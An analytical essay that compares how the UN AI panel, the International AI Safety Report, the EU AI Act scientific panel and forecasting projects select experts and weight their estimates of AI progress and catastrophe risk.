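Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's summaries. UN documents answer this fairly well, as they state that members had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues' complaint about evidence is less well answered. The panel warns that developers often test their own systems, yet it relies on results from developers and organisations close to them, and Tucker and colleagues found no explanation of how it corrects for that.

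### Nominees who advise a chair

The 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, each nominate one person to the *International AI Safety Report*'s expert advisory panel, which has no open call. The UK government's July 2025 list of members includes Canada's chief science adviser and a Brazilian professor of mathematics and computing, while Australia had yet to name anyone. Governments may nominate civil servants or independent academics and need not explain their choice.

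These nominees have less influence than their titles suggest, because they only advise. They comment on the content and are supposed to promote the findings at home, while Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, works with a separate group of writers. This resembles the arrangement the seismic committee recommended for nuclear plants, in which an integrator hears all the experts, writes up the range of views and takes responsibility for the result. Critics therefore know who is responsible if the Safety Report misrepresents a field, but the UN panel has no integrator.

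The report's written principles, as the UK government summarises them, require its writers to acknowledge where experts disagree and why, and to consider the wider expert community as well as those taking part. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues set out the opposing views on loss of control, as the principles require. But they reported that "some" experts hold one view and "others" another, without counting them. The 40% expert's view would certainly appear in the text, but the reader would not learn whether half the field held it or one person in a hundred.

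The Safety Report has a narrower political base than the UN panel. Its 30 countries make up about a sixth of the UN's membership, and Britain, as the summit's host, chose which countries to invite. But the report avoided a year of negotiations over a resolution.

The two bodies also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for proof, and draw on much the same research into how long AI agents can work alone. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than a government might think, just as a second expert who trained with the first adds little to a panel.

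### Experts for a regulator

The EU's scientific panel has a narrower job than the UN panel and more direct influence on companies. Its members advise on general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* lists their tasks, which include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on which models fall under the strictest rules and helping to develop tests. An alert can prompt the AI Office to investigate a particular model, whereas the UN panel is not allowed to recommend policy.

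Experts apply to the European Commission, which appoints them to the scientific panel. The Commission's *Article 3 Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel* caps the panel at 60 members, and *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) gives their term as two years. Candidates may include with their applications a statement from a public authority in their own country vouching for their expertise (European Commission, 2025). This gives governments a small part in the process, although such a statement mainly shows that the authority knows the candidate.

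No country may have more than three nationals on the EU's 60-member panel. That is 5% of the seats, the same share as the UN's limit of two out of 40. When two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the underrepresented sex. So the EU puts expertise first and then limits concentration, while the UN Secretary-General had to weigh expertise and balance together.

What happens to the advice also differs. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission that chose the experts, decides what to do with their advice. A company that disagrees with a decision can challenge the Commission in court, so the Commission is accountable for the outcome. The experts answer mainly to the Commission.

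### Company posts and donors

Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The panel lists only two members under the United States, so at least two of the four are listed under other countries. A limit on nationalities therefore does little to limit companies' influence, so the separate limit per employer is useful. Even so, employees of a few firms in one country hold a tenth of the seats on a body that assesses such firms' products.

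There is a decent argument for including company employees, because outsiders know less about how companies build and test their systems, and a panel without any insiders could get basic facts wrong. Oweke worries that an employee might hold back without anyone asking, since some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing employees' unfavourable research.

As "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff, the UN panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and for as long as they serve. But the General Assembly didn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it set no rule for when a member must sit out a discussion.

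Other bodies do more, as Tucker and colleagues describe. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors declare theirs confidentially to a standing committee. The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these. Article 68 requires members of the EU panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to declare their interests publicly. The four UN panel members who work for technology firms that provide AI could not serve on the EU panel. The EU gives up their inside knowledge, but unlike the UN, it can legally require the companies to provide information.

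Funding raises a similar question. The UN panel's report thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The Assembly wanted voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors barely meets that request because, as Tucker and colleagues note, the panel didn't publish the amounts, any conditions or the split between money and help in kind. They stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They also disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website that published their article has received Omidyar money.

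In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

UN documents support only part of this. They confirm that a private technology-linked fund helps to pay for the panel and that every member must declare conflicts. Neither company is among the named donors. The resolution and the panel's report don't cover who finances the organisations where members work, so they can't be used to confirm or refute a link between a particular member and a funder of OpenAI. The acknowledgement is less dramatic than it sounds, since the Assembly told candidates to disclose their conflicts but did not exclude those who had them. The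 weak point is that the resolution doesn't require anyone to act on a declared conflict.

Performance weights would not fix this, because a member with a stake in a company could still slant their answers to the target questions. Publishing the declarations of interest would take much less work and do more good.

### Disputes over definitions and priorities

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's wording by comparing official definitions of AI since 2019. That year the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The EU restored the reference to design in the AI Act. The UN panel describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither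 designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that lawmakers who copy this language will overlook the people responsible, and thinks it reflects Bengio's concern with AI systems that escape their makers' intentions.

The comparison of the texts is persuasive, but the explanation is less so, because the OECD had removed human objectives from its definition more than two years before the panel first met. The panel also wrote, as Salvaggio acknowledges, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. A reader of the whole report would be unlikely to conclude that nobody is responsible, though a lawyer who quotes only the definition might.

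Tucker and colleagues object that the panel emphasizes the most advanced models and catastrophic risks over harms from existing systems, and so reflects the research interests of its best-known members. This is debatable, since the summary's discussion of risks begins with child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes and harm to users' mental health, and two of the seven chapters on specific domains deal with human rights, culture and children. Their criticism of the panel's method is stronger. The panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether an emphasis comes from the evidence or from the panel's membership.

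Calibration questions could not settle either dispute, because neither the definition of AI nor the proper share of a report for children's safety has a true value for experts to estimate. Here it makes sense to give each region and discipline a voice, and Tucker and colleagues are in effect complaining that some voices counted for more. The harder question of which research communities count as experts on AI has no true value to estimate either.

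### One voice each

The UN panel fits what Cooke and Goossens call political consensus. Its designers defined groups by nationality, region, sex, level of development and employer, limited or balanced the seats for each, and gave every member the same formal standing. The Safety Report's advisory panel is a simpler version, with one nominee per country. The EU panel combines political consensus with a test of credentials and independence, which members must pass first.

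Under this design, no country's scientists can determine the result alone, and a small state such as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has one member, has as much formal say as Japan. The report is also harder to dismiss as the work of one bloc, and the 117 governments that appointed the panel will find it awkward to call its members unqualified later. Members do not receive public scores, which probably helps with recruitment. The design does not require good calibration questions, which are scarce for the gravest risks.

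Panel members with equal standing can still have unequal influence. If a panel of 40 took a simple average of its members' probabilities, each member would have a weight of 2.5%. When members draft a report together, their influence depends on who writes the first version, who speaks English most fluently, who can attend an online meeting held in the middle of the night, and when the chair ends the discussion. Their actual weights might range from almost zero to a large share, and there is no record of them.

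The panel's judgment is also untested. The UN selected people for their expertise, which in practice means their records and reputations. The UN's *Panel Members* page introduces Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist. Citations did not reliably predict accuracy on the reactor accident panels, and about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's larger collection failed a 5% test of statistical accuracy. If the UN panel's 40 members are no better at judging uncertainty than those experts, about 30 of them would fail too, though they may well be better.

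Regional balance doesn't remove an error that all the regions share, as the reactor accident panel on settling particles showed. Members from 37 countries have mostly read the same studies of AI, many of them written by companies that sell AI or by organisations close to those companies. If those studies overstate or understate what AI can do, a panel of 40 equally weighted members will repeat the error, and the panel's legitimacy will make it more credible.

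The UN panel could use calibration questions to look for such an error without changing any member's standing, as the partners in the reactor accident studies did. Its report cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year. Each of the 40 members could have written down a range for the following year's figure, and the 2027 report could have shown how many of the ranges contained the actual figure.

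## Scoring AI experts on their forecasts

Forecasters were making numerical predictions about AI progress long before the UN panel existed, and many of those predictions can now be checked. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American funder, commissioned a set of AI questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 of the 111 questions as clearly resolved by June 2023. AI therefore offers calibration questions of the kind Hanea and Nane rank highest, which are predictions in the experts' own field with answers due soon. It is much less clear that someone who can predict next year's AI test scores can also judge the chance of a catastrophe.

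### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people gave probabilities for disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and also answered many shorter-term questions. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years. Inviting superforecasters is already a kind of performance weighting, since they are chosen for their past accuracy.

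The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar, in an overview written with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
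| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

AI divided experts and superforecasters more than any other subject, and nuclear war divided them least.

The tournament's experts were unrepresentative of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. A census of AI researchers would have to correct for this imbalance before weighting the experts.

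A question's wording can matter more than either. When the institute asked the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested that.

### Four months of argument

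The organisers put participants into teams, took them through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. This explanation fits the participants most worried about AI, who gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

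The format may also have kept participants' views from moving closer together. One participant described being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for feedback. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In the ground motion workshops that did bring earthquake scientists closer together, the scientists talked face to face.

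In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The equal-weight average is just over 10%, barely enough to trigger the 10% rule from the earlier example, although neither group's estimate is close to 10%.

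### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for questions with deadlines after 2030 the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and earn more the closer they come. Panels could use these scores to weight experts before the outcomes are known, which would lower the estimate of AI risk. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted others' answers gave a median 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. The median for the top fifth of superforecasters was 1.82%.

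There are good reasons not to use these scores as weights. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that they may know one another's views, since they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The method also lacks what Cooke calls empirical control, because it compares opinions with opinions.

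It does test how well experts can judge what their whole community thinks, which the seismic committee relied on but never measured. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. An expert with an outlying view may therefore honestly overestimate how many colleagues share it.

### What the first answers showed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Four concerned what AI systems could do. Three asked about scores on standard tests (MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long texts), and the fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July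 2025. Both groups had thought these outcomes unlikely:

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts' better record may therefore be due as much to enthusiasm for the subject as to insight.

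Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, more than five times that gap. But there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

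The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their views on risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Weighting a large panel by this record would therefore give roughly the same estimate of catastrophe as equal weights. On a small panel the outcome could be worse, because if the optimised cutoff left only one person with any weight, the panel would in effect be adopting one member's opinion at random.

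One reason for the missing correlation is that optimists and pessimists answer the short-term questions alike. The organisers compared the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement. Calibration questions can't separate people who give the same answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar result from a separate survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

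### Six ways to weight the same forecasts

The published group figures are enough to show how much weighting by track record can change a panel's answer. Suppose a government wants a single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and treats the AI experts as one expert and the superforecasters as another, each giving their group's median.

The Classical Model needs ranges, which the published figures don't include. A simpler rule makes each group's weight proportional to the probability it gave to the actual outcomes. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI questions gives 0.0020 for the experts and 0.000031 for the superforecasters, so the experts get about 65 times the weight, or 98.5% of the total. This calculation treats the questions as independent, but the same rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes. If the four count as one question, the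 ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, and the experts get 74% of the weight.

| Whose forecasts count, and for how much | Weight on the AI experts | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only, because of their earlier record | 0% | 2.1% |
| Best fifth of each group at predicting other participants, groups equal | 50% | 2.4% |
| Everyone, one vote per person | 25% | 4.6% |
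| Everyone, groups equal | 50% | 7.1% |
| Weights from the four AI questions, counted as one | 74% | 9.4% |
| Weights from the four AI questions, counted separately | 98.5% | 11.9% |

Weights based on all 38 questions would be nearly equal, so they also give about 7%. Only the last row reaches 10%. Four of the six rows use some kind of track record, including those with the lowest and highest estimates. A government that announces it will "go by past performance" therefore settles very little unless it also says which performance it means.

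Waiting for the catastrophe questions to resolve won't do much to show which group deserves more weight. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability to there being no catastrophe by the end of 2030, and experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs by then, equal starting weights would shift to 50.1% for the superforecasters and 49.9% for the experts. A century without a catastrophe would lower the experts' weight only to about 47%.

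Other questions due in 2030 will distinguish the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so if he does, the experts' weight would grow ninefold relative to the superforecasters'. But that question mainly tests views on how fast AI will advance, and someone who is right about that can still be wrong about the danger.

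### A panel that forecasts every month

Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Repeated surveys suit a fast-moving field, and the forecast dates for several early questions have already passed.

Todd, a writer on AI and one of the panel's forecasters, compared forecasts with events for Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some of the panel's forecasts look like this:

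| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
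| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The first forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports that a model reached the figure forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected faster progress than most, but still forecast a score of only 32% for the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment yet.

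According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Performance weights based on these questions would give more influence to people who sell AI, which may be right for forecasting next year's test scores but not for estimating the danger from their own products.

Weights can also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier, rating on a ten-level scale how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. Nine months of news apparently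 narrowed the gap more than four months of argument did in 2022, although the questions were different. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, against 2030 for the experts. A panel that had based fixed weights on the 2025 results would have favoured the experts just as the superforecasters were correcting their mistake.

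### Testing one part of the risk estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of catastrophe from May and June 2026, using the tournament's threshold of the death of 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a figure of 5% without any assumption about the speed of progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12%, but they were a much smaller group, and the different mix of people may explain as much of the fall as any change of mind.

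The speed of progress changes the experts' estimate about as much as the choice between experts and superforecasters did in 2022, and calibration questions can test forecasts of speed. A panel could therefore apply performance weights only to its members' forecasts of speed, and not to their opinions on how dangerous rapid progress would be. Suppose the members on average see a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 77% chance of slow progress, leaving out the institute's middle scenario. With a risk of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, the combined risk is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. If the members with the best records on AI progress see a 60% chance of rapid progress, the combined risk rises to 6.8%.

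Scoring AI experts on their forecasts would narrow the dispute over extinction risk but not end it. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Without the assumption, their estimates were 0.225% and 2%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after AGI arrived, for which there is no track record.

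The method also needs an accurate measure of how likely each member thinks rapid progress is, and the institute's first attempt was flawed. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone who is sure that progress will be hard to classify, with about a quarter of the panel calling it rapid, would give the same answer as someone who sees a one in four chance of unmistakably rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that analysts can score. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

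Vague target questions often make forecasts hard to score, but precise ones can exclude closely related events. In a 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because the models had already been released.

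The most useful calibration questions may be about harms worse than a bad test result but less severe than a global catastrophe. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such events are closer to the target questions than programming scores are, but a panel might have to wait years for enough of them to score its experts. Annual figures would arrive sooner, such as the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. Experts forecast that these losses will be $25 billion for 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, after nearly $21 billion in 2025. The institute would have done better to ask for an unconditional range as well, since nobody will know until 2030 which scenario came true.

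The panel's latest published survey, from June and July 2026, asked about AI's benefits. Most of the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* are for 2050 or 2100, so they are as hard to score as forecasts of AI's risks.

AI models can now forecast too, which removes one of the critics' objections to performance weights, that experts answer too few questions. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. The institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September the median was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, about the same as the AI experts' forecast in 2022. The institute gives the four models equal influence, although their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

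AI models appear to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do, and reweighting cannot correct an error that nearly every forecaster shares. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In early summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September.

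### Whether governments should use these probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of extinction from AI, however anyone combines them. They see three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing about losing control of a superintelligent machine from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. The second is theory. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which a forecaster can back up only with a good record on other questions.

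Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no record could be good enough. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. G can overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but the two differ only on the 1% of events that are very unlikely, and even there their scores barely differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing F is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

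Their figures assume that F and G forecast different events. On a panel both would answer the same questions, and they would agree exactly on 99 in every 100, so most of the noise would cancel out. With the logarithmic score, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is about a hundred times as many as a typical panel answers. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths from today's AI wouldn't help either, because people worry about systems that don't exist yet.

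The other half of the essay is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that this matters most when the costs fall unevenly, as they would if a state stopped companies from releasing AI models openly. A company cannot examine a justification like "Our best forecaster says 12%." This objection is stronger against performance weights than against equal weights, because rational consensus binds the parties who accepted the method in advance, and the people who would bear the costs were probably not among them.

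In a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for such events are useful for policy because they let anyone check later who was right about AI progress, which makes people accountable. She sees them as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions. Hickman had worked on the 2022 tournament and was employed by Metaculus when she wrote the reply, so she had a stake in forecasting. Her argument is persuasive for AI progress, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts can help, but weaker for extinction, because nobody will be able to check those forecasts.

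Aryeh Englander raised a more awkward objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development. Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high, since uncertainty leaves both possibilities open. In the earlier example, a government that considers only measures worth taking when the risk is near zero has in practice given no weight to the expert who put it at 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it's still a choice about weights, and forecasting records can't justify it.

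Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in the essay that anyone who used the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters beat specialists. But when the first questions resolved, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI questions.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that experts' subjective judgments may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can ask for them in forms other than probabilities, for example by asking what people would do. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks it covered. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their very different estimates of the danger, so a government deciding where to put a little more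 money would not have needed to choose between the two groups. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answers.

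## Panels that put numbers on AI risks

Organisers of forecasting tournaments can see each participant's track record and could use it to weight their forecasts. Two other recent projects estimated AI risks without such records. In late 2025 a team led from MIT asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to end in catastrophe. At about the same time SaferAI, a French non-profit, asked nine cybersecurity specialists how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Both weighted their experts equally. Researchers have since tried replacing the experts with language models, which can answer far more test questions than people have time for.

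### How 272 people became a panel

The MIT project was a *Delphi study*, a survey run in rounds so that participants can see the group's answers and reasons and then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the ratings, one another's anonymous comments, and summaries written by a language model.

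Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as anyone with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions concerning harm from AI. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, think tank or government agency, or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers screened people with questions at the start of the survey, so they relied largely on what people said about themselves.

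Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, and 163 of them completed the survey. The invitees came from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and from participants' suggestions. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the participants whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe and two people were from Africa. Nine participants worked for a company that builds the most advanced models.

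The panel is therefore a poor guide to what the whole field thinks, because nobody knows how these 272 people differ from the rest. It doesn't represent a political consensus either, since the organisers sought variety but set no quotas for countries or interests.

Participants also decided which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, in effect giving themselves a weight of one or zero on each. As a result, 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm. Specialists didn't always exaggerate the danger they study, though Saeri and colleagues raise that possibility. Over-reliance on AI came eighth when all 272 participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th in the severity ratings of the people who claimed expertise in it.

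### What the averages hide

For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organisations and governments keep their present practices and add no measures specific to AI. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description to a sentence because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. They admit that participants may have imagined quite different policies.

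The organisers then averaged the answers, giving everyone who rated a risk the same weight. The five risks with the highest average severity came out like this:

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
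| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how far the average might move with a different draw of similar experts. They would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a slightly different group might not have placed it among the 18 risks that reached that level. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (based on answers from 34 people), and inequality and unemployment.

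A panel's average could be 21% because all its members gave estimates near 21%, or because a quarter of them said 75% and the rest 3%. Saeri and colleagues report that participants broadly agreed on the typical level of harm but were most divided, and sharply so, on the probability of catastrophe. When opinion is divided this way, the highest estimates contribute most of the average, as they did with the earthquake experts at Livermore. The team has published its data, so a government that distrusts averages could look at the spread of estimates instead.

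The 18 figures also can't be combined into one, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it.

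The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem than the weights. It covers more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms such as "global democratic collapse", so one participant may have had a pandemic in mind and another a bad year for online fraud. During a trial with six experts, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI-related harms seemed to have passed that already. The level below still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion is neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". The question therefore fails EPA's clairvoyant test, and changing the weights cannot fix that.

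Equal weights are better suited to the part of the study in which participants rated who should be responsible for dealing with each risk. They mostly chose the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call disagreement here largely normative, because it depends on where people think liability should lie. No one can be scored against a true answer, so the remaining question is whose views the panel should include. The experts rated members of the public among the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the panel included no one in that capacity.

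### Why nobody had to pass a test

Saeri and colleagues did not ask calibration questions. They say they chose specialists over proven forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, and they concede that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated as a result. The survey was also already long. The team did not divide the risks more finely because participants could not have sustained the extra work over three rounds, and ten calibration questions on each risk would have added 240 more.

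The team could have asked all participants a few questions about year-end figures, such as reported losses from cybercrime. Participants answered in autumn 2025 and the results appeared in June 2026, so those figures could have come out in between. Comparing them with the answers would have shown whether the panel as a whole was overconfident, even if the team had kept equal weights.

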